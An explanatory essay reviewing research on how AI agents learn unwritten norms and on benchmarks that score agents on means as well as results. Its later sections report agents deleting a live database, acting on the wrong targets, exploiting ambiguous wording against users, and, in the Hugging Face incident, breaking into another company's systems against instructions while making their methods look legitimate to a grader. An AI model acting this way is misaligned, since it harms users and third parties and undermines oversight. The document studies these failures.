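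Shakerin and colleagues illustrate this with four animals. Two birds, Tweety and Et, can fly, while Polly the penguin and Kitty the cat can't. FOLD first adds the condition "bird", which removes the cat. Polly is still a counterexample, so FOLD looks for a pattern in the counterexamples and finds "penguin". FOLD therefore learns that birds fly unless they are penguins. FOIL, the older program that FOLD extends, can use "not" from the start, and it learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule is also correct for all four animals, but it wrongly implies that other things, such as tables, can fly.

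To apply FOLD to the coffee log, let the positive examples be the requests for which the helper used the machine. The log must also contain requests for other things, because the 2017 version simply lists all the positive examples if no condition helps on the first pass. Suppose it contains 40 requests for tea, none of which involved the coffee machine. By hand, the main steps are:

1. "Coffee requested" raises the share of machine trips from 29 in 80 to 29 in 40. Doubling the share is worth one unit for each of the 29 positive examples, so the gain is 29.
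2. "Guests" wouldn't improve this rule, but the rule still covers 11 café trips. FOLD swaps the roles and looks for what the café trips have in common. "Guests" raises their share from 11 in 40 to 9 in 10, a gain of about 15.4, and becomes the exception.
3. One machine coffee contradicts the exception, and two café trips fall outside it. If the log contains nothing else that distinguishes these three, FOLD has to deal with them by listing individual cases.

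The first two steps produce the default rule and exception that a person would probably write down. The third is less sensible. Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD's rules always cover every positive example and no negative one, so it can't accept a good rule that fails one time in ten. Shakerin's *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) describes a later version that also limits rule length to help identify noise. This version looks for exceptions even if no condition helps on the first pass, so it wouldn't need the tea. It still picks one condition at a time, and Shakerin acknowledges that picking the best condition at each step may not lead to the best set of rules.

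With more information about the odd cases, FOLD might find a pattern in them. In another example, birds and planes normally fly, penguins and damaged planes don't, and "superpenguins" do. FOLD learns a separate rule for the superpenguins. If the log recorded that the requester who gave her guests machine coffee was in a hurry, FOLD could learn a rule about hurrying in the same way, although that rule would rest on a single case.

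Shakerin and colleagues used ten public data sets, none of which involved requests, to test a version that also handles numbers. It was more accurate than ALEPH, an established program for learning rules, on six sets, equally accurate on three and slightly worse on one. The largest improvement was on a set of 125 credit decisions, where its accuracy was 81%, compared with 53% for ALEPH. Four of the rules it learned from that set had exceptions.

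### Counting what people mention

The learner may have only the text of the requests. Suppose people in the office name the source when they want coffee from the café and otherwise say "Get me a coffee." A learner that counts the sources people name will find 11 mentions of the café and none of the machine. It will conclude that coffee comes from the café, which is the reverse of the real rule. Even if people named the machine one time in ten when they wanted it, the learner would count about three mentions of the machine and 11 of the café.

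This is an example of *reporting bias*, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. People seldom mention what they expect others to assume, so how often something appears in text can be a poor guide to how often it occurs in the world. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples. Writers may not bother to say that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers in Wikipedia and a large collection of books were less likely to give an object's colour if it has one typical colour than if it comes in several.

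The bias can mislead people as well as programs. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research finding that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the poor information in what sighted people say. The bias also makes it harder for language models to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

However, a model trained on text doesn't have to copy how often words appear in it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked language models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier research had found that small models exaggerated reporting bias, but they found that larger ones such as PaLM and GPT-3 did much better, coming closer to human judgements. This is encouraging for common knowledge, which people express indirectly in many places, but the habits of a single office may not appear in any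 text.

If a learner knew that people name the source only when they want something unusual, it could infer that the 29 requests that named no source were for the usual one. It still wouldn't know that the usual source is the machine. To learn that, it would need to see what helpers did. A log of their actions includes trips to the machine even when the request didn't mention it.

### Two exceptions that fit equally well

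Suppose the machine broke down on every day with guests and on no other day. On one of them the helper reached the machine before it failed, which explains the one machine coffee on those days. If the log records faults only by the day, "guests present" and "machine broke down" apply to the same ten requests. "Use the café for guests" and "Use the café on days when the machine breaks down" each match 37 of the 40 entries.

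Statisticians would say the data don't *identify* the rule. Each entry is equally likely under both rules, so Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. Another hundred days of the same kind wouldn't help. The rules differ only for requests made when there are guests and the machine works, or when there are no guests and it breaks down.

An entry from a day with guests and a working machine would be very informative. A request on such a day should lead to the café about nine times in ten if the choice depends on guests, but only about two times in 30 if it depends on faults. A single café trip would therefore multiply the odds in favour of the guest rule by 13.5. A helper who can't wait for such a day can ask somebody why people went to the café.

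A learner can also rule out some conditions by working out why an action succeeded. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) describes an instructor who wants an office door held open and tells a robot to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A robot that only memorised the instruction would use a red block every time. But the object doesn't have to be red or a block. It has to be heavy enough to stay put, perhaps over five pounds, although the instructor never mentioned weight.

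Huffman and Laird built a program called Instructo-Soar that learned in this way while controlling a simulated robot. When given an instruction, the program simulated the action and checked whether the result would achieve the goal. If so, it kept only the features of the situation that success depended on. For instance, after an instructor taught it to pick up a red block by first moving to the yellow table, it learned to move to whichever table held the object. It dropped the table's colour and added a condition that the object must be small enough for the gripper.

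This method needs prior knowledge about what actions do. When Huffman and Laird removed some of that knowledge, the program had to guess which conditions mattered, and it learned a rule for picking up any block, including those too big to grip. It showed its guesses to the instructor, who could add or remove conditions.

An instructor could also teach the program exceptions for situations that weren't present at the time. "If the blue block is metal, then pick up the magnet" taught it to use a magnet for metal blocks, although the blue block wasn't metal. When told never to grasp green blocks, it asked why. If the instructor just said "Trust me", it learned to avoid green blocks. If the instructor explained that green blocks were explosive, it would also avoid blue blocks if it later learned that they were explosive.

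When Instructo-Soar had two ways to reach the same goal, such as lifting a metal block with the gripper or the magnet, it prompted the instructor to choose. The instructor had to choose for each step and couldn't just say "Use the magnet method." Instructo-Soar fully or partly met seven of the 11 requirements that Huffman and Laird set for an agent that people can teach in conversation. It couldn't correct mistaken knowledge, and its simulated world was small and perfectly visible.

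In the office, working out the reasons would rule out irrelevant patterns in the log, such as café trips happening to fall on Tuesdays. It wouldn't show whether guests or faults explained the trips, because either would be a good reason to go to the café. The helper would still need another observation or an answer from a colleague.

### Learning from what people avoid

The log records every coffee as accepted, even when the helper took a colleague's milk, as in the earlier example, and nobody noticed. If helpers do this often, the learner will adopt a means that is frequent but not normal. Recording whether the people affected knew what had happened would help.

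The actions people avoid may be better evidence of what they disapprove of. None of the 40 helpers took a colleague's full cup, although that would have been the quickest way to get a coffee. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) infers norms from this kind of evidence. It assumes that everyone pursues their own interests within a shared set of norms. If an agent passes up something it would want, the learner assigns a higher probability to any norm that would explain why.

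The test used a computer game in which agents collect apples near a river that gradually becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, agents could not take apples from another agent's territory, and those in the cleaner's role had to clean the river when more than 30% of it was dirty. A learner watched them while playing for 300 steps. It started with 68 possible norms and adopted any that reached a probability of 0.95. The table shows the averages over 13 runs.

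| Steps | Share of the five real norms that the learner had adopted | Share of adopted norms that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

The learner found most of the real norms within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. But by the end, about two thirds of the norms it had adopted didn't exist. Based on the averages, a typical learner would follow about 13 norms, of which four were real.

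Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons for this. First, some things never happened for reasons unrelated to norms. The learner inferred that agents weren't allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, but the river never got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Second, the learner updated its belief in each norm separately to save computation, so evidence for one norm didn't reduce its confidence in a similar one that explained the same behaviour. In the office, such a learner would adopt both the guest exception and the fault exception.

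The learner could also miss real norms. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but often failed because they had to chase the cleaners first. The learner took these failures as evidence that the norm didn't exist, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the norm was only 0.4.

In another experiment, three learners started without any established norms and learned from each other. They came to agree on norms, many of which served no purpose. Helpers who copy one another could likewise settle on a habit that no requester wanted.

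*Inverse constraint learning* uses similar evidence to find limits on acceptable actions. The learner knows the demonstrator's goal and looks for a constraint that would explain how they pursued it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) describes a method that searches for more efficient ways the demonstrator could have completed the task, and infers that each of them must break a constraint. At the prices used earlier, the colleague's cup costs €0.50 and the machine €2.50, so a helper who uses the machine has spent an extra €2.00 for some reason.

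But this doesn't show what the constraint is. It might forbid taking anything from a colleague's desk, using a cup that is already full, or getting coffee from anywhere except the machine and the café. Even a constraint that forbids everything except what helpers have already done would fit the log perfectly.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) proposes combining demonstrations of different tasks that share a constraint, and reports that this can identify constraints that would be hard to learn from one task. If helpers also fetch staplers and umbrellas without ever taking them from somebody's desk, the constraint is probably about other people's belongings. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains how this kind of training alternates between two steps:

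1. The program learns to do the task as well as it can under its current guess at the constraint.
2. It adjusts the guess to forbid situations that it gets into and the expert doesn't.

The result is a constraint under which the program behaves like the expert.

An observer may also be unable to tell whether there is a constraint at all. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) points out that many combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour. A helper might leave the cup alone because taking it is forbidden, or because they think the colleague's loss outweighs the €2.00 saved. The difference would matter if the machine and the café were both closed, because a helper with the second reason might then take the cup.

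All these methods assume that the demonstrators knew about the cheaper option. If none of them noticed the kiosk in the lobby, a learner may conclude that it is off limits.

### Learning the norms of a software project

A rule that works in one domain may fail in another. "Use the café for guests" makes little sense in an office whose nearest café is half an hour away, although the wish to give guests good coffee may be the same. An assistant can't tell from one office's log which part of the rule will apply elsewhere. One solution is to learn the rules again for each domain, if that doesn't take too many resources.

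*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RepoNorm that does this for software projects. Work by coding agents, AI programs that carry out programming tasks, can pass every test while ignoring how a project does things. In one example, an agent added a feature to Jinja, a tool for filling in text templates. Its code passed all 171 tests, but the agent left out the entry in the list of changes that the project's guide for contributors requires. The task description hadn't mentioned the list.

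RepoNorm records each norm as a rule, the files it applies to, any condition for applying it, and any exception. Some norms come from written sources such as the guide for contributors. Others come from the code itself, as follows:

1. A language model notices a pattern. Several of Jinja's functions take a list of items and return a single value, and some of them return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty.
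2. It proposes a general rule that all such functions do this.
3. RepoNorm checks other functions for counterexamples. The functions "first", "last", "random", "min" and "max" follow the rule. But "sum" normally returns zero for an empty list, and "join" returns an empty piece of text.
4. It narrows the rule to functions that *pick* an item from the list, then checks again.

RepoNorm also checks whether the supporting cases are independent. "min" and "max" share the same underlying code, so their agreement counts only once. It labels each norm as required, recommended or merely observed, so an agent can tell a habit in the code from something the project requires or recommends.

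He and colleagues tested RepoNorm with 121 programming tasks from six projects, using lighter models from three developers. Each model worked under three conditions: with no extra guidance, with automatically generated documentation, and with RepoNorm's norms. The table shows the average share of relevant norms that the models' work followed. "Contribution norms" include writing tests, updating documentation and following the project's style.

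| | No extra guidance | Generated documentation | RepoNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All norms: DeepSeek | 66% | 66% | 73% |
| All norms: Qwen | 64% | 62% | 69% |
| All norms: Gemini | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Contribution norms: DeepSeek | 34% | 35% | 49% |
| Contribution norms: Qwen | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| Contribution norms: Gemini | 25% | 26% | 33% |

The models already complied with about 88–96% of the norms about how the program should behave, and RepoNorm made no clear difference to that rate. They passed all the tests for a task somewhat more often with RepoNorm, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Very few solutions passed every test and met every relevant norm. The best result was ten out of 121, compared with four for the same model without guidance.

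He et al. compared RepoNorm's output with 160 norms they had compiled separately and found that it had identified only some of them. They also tried having a second language model review the candidates that RepoNorm had held back.

| | Sampled norms that were correct | Reference norms fully covered | Reference norms at least partly covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default version, used in the coding test | 86% | 22% | 39% |
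| After the second review | 75% | 53% | 78% |

The default version adopts fewer false norms than Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which found most of the real norms but adopted many false ones, but it also misses more real norms. A cautious learner suits an agent that applies the norms without checking with anyone. If a person will review the list first, it makes sense to include more doubtful candidates, because rejecting a false norm is easier than thinking of a missing one.

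Learning the norms took about nine minutes for each version of a project, so learning them again for a new domain is practical for software, but using them increased the text that the coding models processed and produced by about a third. The six projects were fairly small and written in Python, and each model tried each task only once under each form of guidance. A language model judged whether the norms were correct. Two people checked 140 of its judgements and agreed with each other on 126, and with the model on 114 of those 126.

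### Writing the rules down instead

Someone who knows the office could settle the question about guests in one sentence: "Use the café for guests, even if the machine is working." Software developers write similar instructions for coding agents in *context files*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agents load at the start of each session. The author can state a rule's reason and exceptions, which a learner would have to guess, but a written rule helps only if the agent follows it.

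Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked this in real projects. They collected 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (sets of changes) that coding agents had made in 268 projects. One language model extracted the instructions from the files, and another wrote a small program to check each instruction that should leave visible evidence in the code. Many instructions dropped out during this process.

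| Stage | Instructions left |
| --- | --- |
| Extracted from the context files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and checkable from the agent's changes | 6,552 |
| With a checking program that passed validation | 4,123 |
| Relevant to at least one commit | 2,053 |

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. But they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% only some of the time. This is partly because about a quarter of the instructions applied to just one commit, where the result could only be 0% or 100%. Among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86% either always or never.

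On average, agents followed instructions in files written for GitHub Copilot 66% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Code and 51% for OpenAI Codex. Only the difference between Copilot and Claude Code held up when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with little evidence. Agents also followed instructions about how to write the code more often than those about testing (64% versus 49%).

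These figures are rough because the checking programs made mistakes. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the programs and found that 71% correctly checked the instruction. Many of the faulty ones had turned an example in the context file into a strict requirement, which would understate how often agents followed instructions. Many programs also reported success when they found nothing relevant to check. The researchers tried to filter out these cases, but any that remained would overstate how often agents followed instructions. The study also can't show how often agents would have done the same thing without the instruction.

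Written rules are also limited to what people think to write down. Authors tend to leave out whatever seems obvious, for the same reason requesters do, so context files can have reporting bias too. Voria and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,300 context files, in which about 70% covered implementation details but only 14.5% mentioned security.

The two approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A program can search for habits nobody has written down, and a person can then say which ones matter and why. RepoNorm has a web page where developers can accept or reject uncertain norms, though He and colleagues didn't use it in their coding tests. In the office, the program could present the guest exception and the fault exception side by side, and anyone who had worked there for a month could say which was right.

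## Checking whether the intended means was used

Suppose the helper brings the requester a full cup of coffee. The request mentioned only the coffee, and the cup looks the same whether it came from the machine or from a colleague's desk, so anyone who judges the helper by the result alone will approve either way. Whether an assistant learned the office's rules from a log or received them in writing, somebody has to check how it got the coffee to find out whether it follows them.

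### Scoring the result and the method separately

Recent tests of AI agents use three scores. *Completion* is the share of attempts that reach the goal, *compliance* is the share that break no constraint, and *success* is the share that do both. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, three helpers each receive 100 requests for coffee, and the only constraint is to leave other people's drinks alone.

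| Helper | Completion | Compliance | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes a colleague's cup 25 times, brings nothing 5 times | **95%** | 75% | 70% |
| Takes a colleague's cup twice, brings nothing 20 times | 80% | 98% | **78%** |
| Never leaves the desk | 0% | **100%** | 0% |

A different helper ranks first on each score. Rankings also differed by measure in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with business software. The model that most often respected stated prohibitions, on 95.2% of the tasks that had any, ranked 14th out of 16 overall.

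Success is the best single score of the three, but it scores a missing coffee the same as a stolen one, so reporting all three helps. Compliance covers only part of what the requester intended. If she can't stand machine coffee, a helper who uses the machine breaks no rule but still brings the wrong drink.

A fair check therefore needs some preparation:

1. Before the attempt, write down the goal, the constraints and the means that the requester would accept.
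2. Make sure that at least one acceptable means can reach the goal.
3. Record what the agent does as well as the final result.
4. Score completion and compliance separately, then count the attempts that pass both.
5. If the agent stops early, note whether it asked a question, refused or simply failed.

The second step helps avoid blaming an agent for breaking a rule when it had no other way to finish. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 648 tasks, four times each. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one attempt reached the goal without a forbidden action. In another 5%, every attempt that reached the goal broke a rule, so those tasks may have had no permitted solution.

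### When nobody mentions the constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a request leaves something out. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory, and wrote seven versions of each. One version gave all the necessary information. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five models, each with four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), and ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

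The scoring followed the original task in every version. A program scored completion by checking the final state and any required steps. It scored compliance by checking the log of the agent's actions, so an agent that read a forbidden password file failed even if it set the permissions correctly.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
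| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the last two rows, unclear or missing constraints lowered completion by 2.1 points and compliance by 73.0 points. With the constraints missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full information, but every completed run broke a rule. Someone who measured only completion would conclude that leaving out the rules did no harm. They might also choose the wrong model. When the constraints were ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower.

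Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average result for the same model and harness given full information. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When constraints were unclear or missing, average compliance rose only from about 26% to 30%, even though the method assumes every question gets a complete answer.

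The estimated gain was small because agents seldom asked. Judging from the published figures, they asked in at most about one run in ten when the constraints were missing. An agent that doesn't suspect a restriction sees no risk of error, so even a good rule for when to ask won't lead it to ask.

The main objection to this test is that it holds agents to rules nobody told them. A careful agent might guess that it shouldn't open somebody's passwords, but other rules are harder to guess. The ambiguous version of one scheduling task forbids clearly secret material but describes certain profile tools as resources for the job. An agent that uses those tools isn't obviously careless. When all 20 combinations of model and harness score zero, the rules may have been impossible to infer. The same agents complied 98.7% of the time when they had full information, so the low scores mostly show how much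 they depend on being told the rules.

### When the request doesn't identify the target

An agent can also take the right kind of action on the wrong object. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a company's test system when it deleted the live database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and presents UnderSpecBench, which tests agents for such errors when they run and update software systems.

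The test has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or rolling back a release. Each family has one correct action and 32 wordings, which vary in three ways:

- how clearly they state the action (four levels);
- how precisely they identify the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" (four levels);
- whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system (two levels).

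This gives 2,208 prompts, which Ji and colleagues tried on five combinations of agent software and model. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had carried out the intended action, whether it had changed the wrong object, and whether it had done more than necessary.

Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination. This range shows how reliable their actions were. Across all runs, including those in which they did nothing, the rate was 27.0–46.3%, which shows how often a user would find damage afterwards.

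The precision of the target mattered most. The percentages below cover only runs in which the agent acted. The last two rows can overlap, since an agent can change the wrong object and also do more than necessary.

| | Target fully named | Target at its vaguest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the intended action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Changed the wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Did more than necessary | 31.4% | 87.0% |

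Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), although greater possible damage is a reason to stop and ask.

How often agents asked questions depended on both the model and the software around it. DeepSeek V4 asked a question in 1.7% of its runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.5% when running in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but 10.5% in OpenCode. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that can see several old branches has an obvious reason to ask which one is meant. A missing constraint leaves no list of options to ask about, which may be why the agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about constraints.

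These results describe agents working without supervision, since the researchers had turned off all requests for confirmation. Turning them on might help less than expected, because users may approve most requests anyway. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The test also accepts only one action per task, so an agent that finds a sensible alternative gets no credit. When the wording fits several branches equally well, even a careful agent can't tell which one the test counts as correct. The 8.6% therefore shows that guessing works badly, but it doesn't cover agents that ask instead.

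### When the request sounds complete

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios, set on a simulated iPhone, in which a request seems to need no clarification until one looks at the circumstances. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. Connecting the earbuds does what the user said, but the phone is playing in stereo with the sound shifted to one side. The agent therefore also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the setting changes. It can find all this out by checking the phone's settings.

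An agent passed a scenario only if it met every criterion, typically three to five. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without looking for relevant information, or turned on a feature but missed another setting it depended on.

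The pass rate doesn't show how often these models fail at ordinary requests, because the makers selected the scenarios for difficulty. A program revised each draft until a leading model failed or the attempts ran out. The makers then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. If every leading model could handle 90 of 100 drafts, the makers would discard those 90 and report results for what remained. Agents also couldn't ask the user anything.

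### Newer models

Newer models do somewhat better on the same scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of 30 models, with 53.2%, in the March 2026 update of *Implicit intelligence*, a leaderboard from Labelbox, the company that made the test. More time to reason helped some models a great deal but made GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 slightly worse.

*ANCHOR* (October 2026) tests whether agents follow a software project's constraints when they change its code. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best compliance result, but it met every item on a checklist of constraints in only 19.0% of the tasks, though it completed 43.6%. At least 24.6% of the tasks therefore ended with working code that broke some constraint. The standard is demanding, since a single missed item fails the checklist.

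*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), also from October, reports a test with 64 software and research tasks. In the main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. According to the records, most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with partial instructions like this one than with full ones. A simulated user told the agent what had gone wrong after each failed attempt, but the gap remained after four attempts. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than as a complete specification, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points.

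None of these tests included the strongest models available in December 2026, which might do better.

### Who decides what was intended

For these tests, each team fixes the right answer in advance, but on a different basis. Huang and colleagues use the fully specified version of the task, while Ji and colleagues use documented incidents and the behaviour of the tools involved. Incidents and tool behaviour are good evidence that a certain action does harm, but weaker evidence that only one action would have been acceptable.

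Liu and colleagues take the correct requirements from the project and deliberately include some that the user doesn't know about. Their test therefore measures whether the agent does what the project needs, which may not be what the user had in mind. The shop owner would surely be glad not to charge anyone twice, but an agent trained to look past the instruction could also replace a method that the user had chosen for good reasons. In 100 real conversations between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful additions from the project itself, but would probably have needed the user for the other 48%.

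Sirdeshmukh and Wetter relied on judgement. One author revised each scenario, and two independent experts then had to agree that users would share the expectation behind it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that people of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds might expect something else. In one scenario, a user turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment, and they suggest that emergency contacts may still need to get through. Many patients would want that, but others would want the phone to stay silent and would be annoyed if an assistant made exceptions.

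Test makers could reduce this problem by asking people who make such requests which means they would accept, before they see any results. If nine out of ten objected to receiving a colleague's coffee, the test could count it as a violation. If five out of ten objected to machine coffee, there would be no single right answer, and the test should give credit for asking the requester. The timing of the survey matters because people may forgive a method they dislike once it has worked.

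### Misreading and unwillingness

A low score doesn't show why the agent used the wrong means. The helper who brings a colleague's cup may think the requester meant that one, or may know she didn't and take it anyway to save a trip. More information would help only in the first case.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found a way to tell whether a model has misunderstood a request or is exploiting its ambiguity. They told a model to keep as many of its gold rings as possible, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Handing over a single ring arguably satisfies the words, though most people who ask for some rings want more than one. Across different objects, prices and quantities, Llama-3.1-70B gave away just one object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one or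 more than one, it always answered correctly. Other models understood the request equally well and gave more, so noticing the ambiguity did not inevitably lead a model to exploit it.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues used card-game rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. They swapped the payoffs between otherwise identical cases, so a model that always preferred the same reading would gain in one case and lose in the other. Several models tended to switch to whichever reading had the higher payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most, but no model did it consistently. The larger models were capable of applying the rules, since they followed them at least 92% of the time when only one reading was possible.

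A similar experiment with tax rules is harder to interpret. Many models predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay *less* tax, so by their predictions, choosing the lower rate may not have gone against anyone's wishes.

These experiments show that a model can understand a request and still exploit its wording, but they don't show that models do so without a reason. The competing goal came from the researchers' instructions, so the model was obeying one party at another's expense. The models were also old by late 2026, and each exchange lasted only one turn. Asking a model directly what the user wants may also lead it to consider a question it otherwise wouldn't have. In one published example, however, Llama wrote in its reasoning that "some" is ambiguous and picked the smallest number to keep more pencils.

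### The dispute over the Hugging Face instructions

The same distinction is central to a dispute about a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to obtain a secret code, the "flag", to prove it had succeeded.

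On one reading, the agents were doing what they had been told to do. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* cites experts who say the models were pursuing the goal people had given them, in ways nobody had anticipated. OpenAI likewise called the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test. Several facts support this reading. The instructions clearly defined success as obtaining the flag. The benchmark's published prompt restricts the final solution to the known flaw but sets no rules for how the agent may search for a solution. The task itself was to break into software, so an agent couldn't assume that all hacking was forbidden.

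On the other reading, the agents broke their instructions and knew it. The main evidence is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report that the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw and would fail if they used another approach. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's systems. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

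The test did push agents towards other methods. Its developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, so many agents couldn't reach their goal within the rules. Some also received requests from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. This helps explain why they looked elsewhere, but an impossible task doesn't give an agent permission to attack another company, and the agents could have reported that the task was impossible.

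The evidence favours the view that the agents broke their instructions, because it shows how the agents understood those instructions. The agents whose reasoning the investigators examined don't seem to have relied on the argument that the wording left the search method open, though a lawyer might make it. The experts may still be right about the motive, since agents can pursue the goal they were given while knowingly ignoring a limit on how to reach it.

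This conclusion has limits. Wijk and colleagues used only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents understood that they were breaking the rules. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the records. Most of the transcripts came from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, so this sample can't indicate how many of the tens of thousands of agents in the test would have ignored the same instructions. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain its actions.

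The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they worked hard to make their methods look legitimate. But according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer didn't review the transcripts, so an agent could have earned a perfect score with the right flag no matter how it got it.
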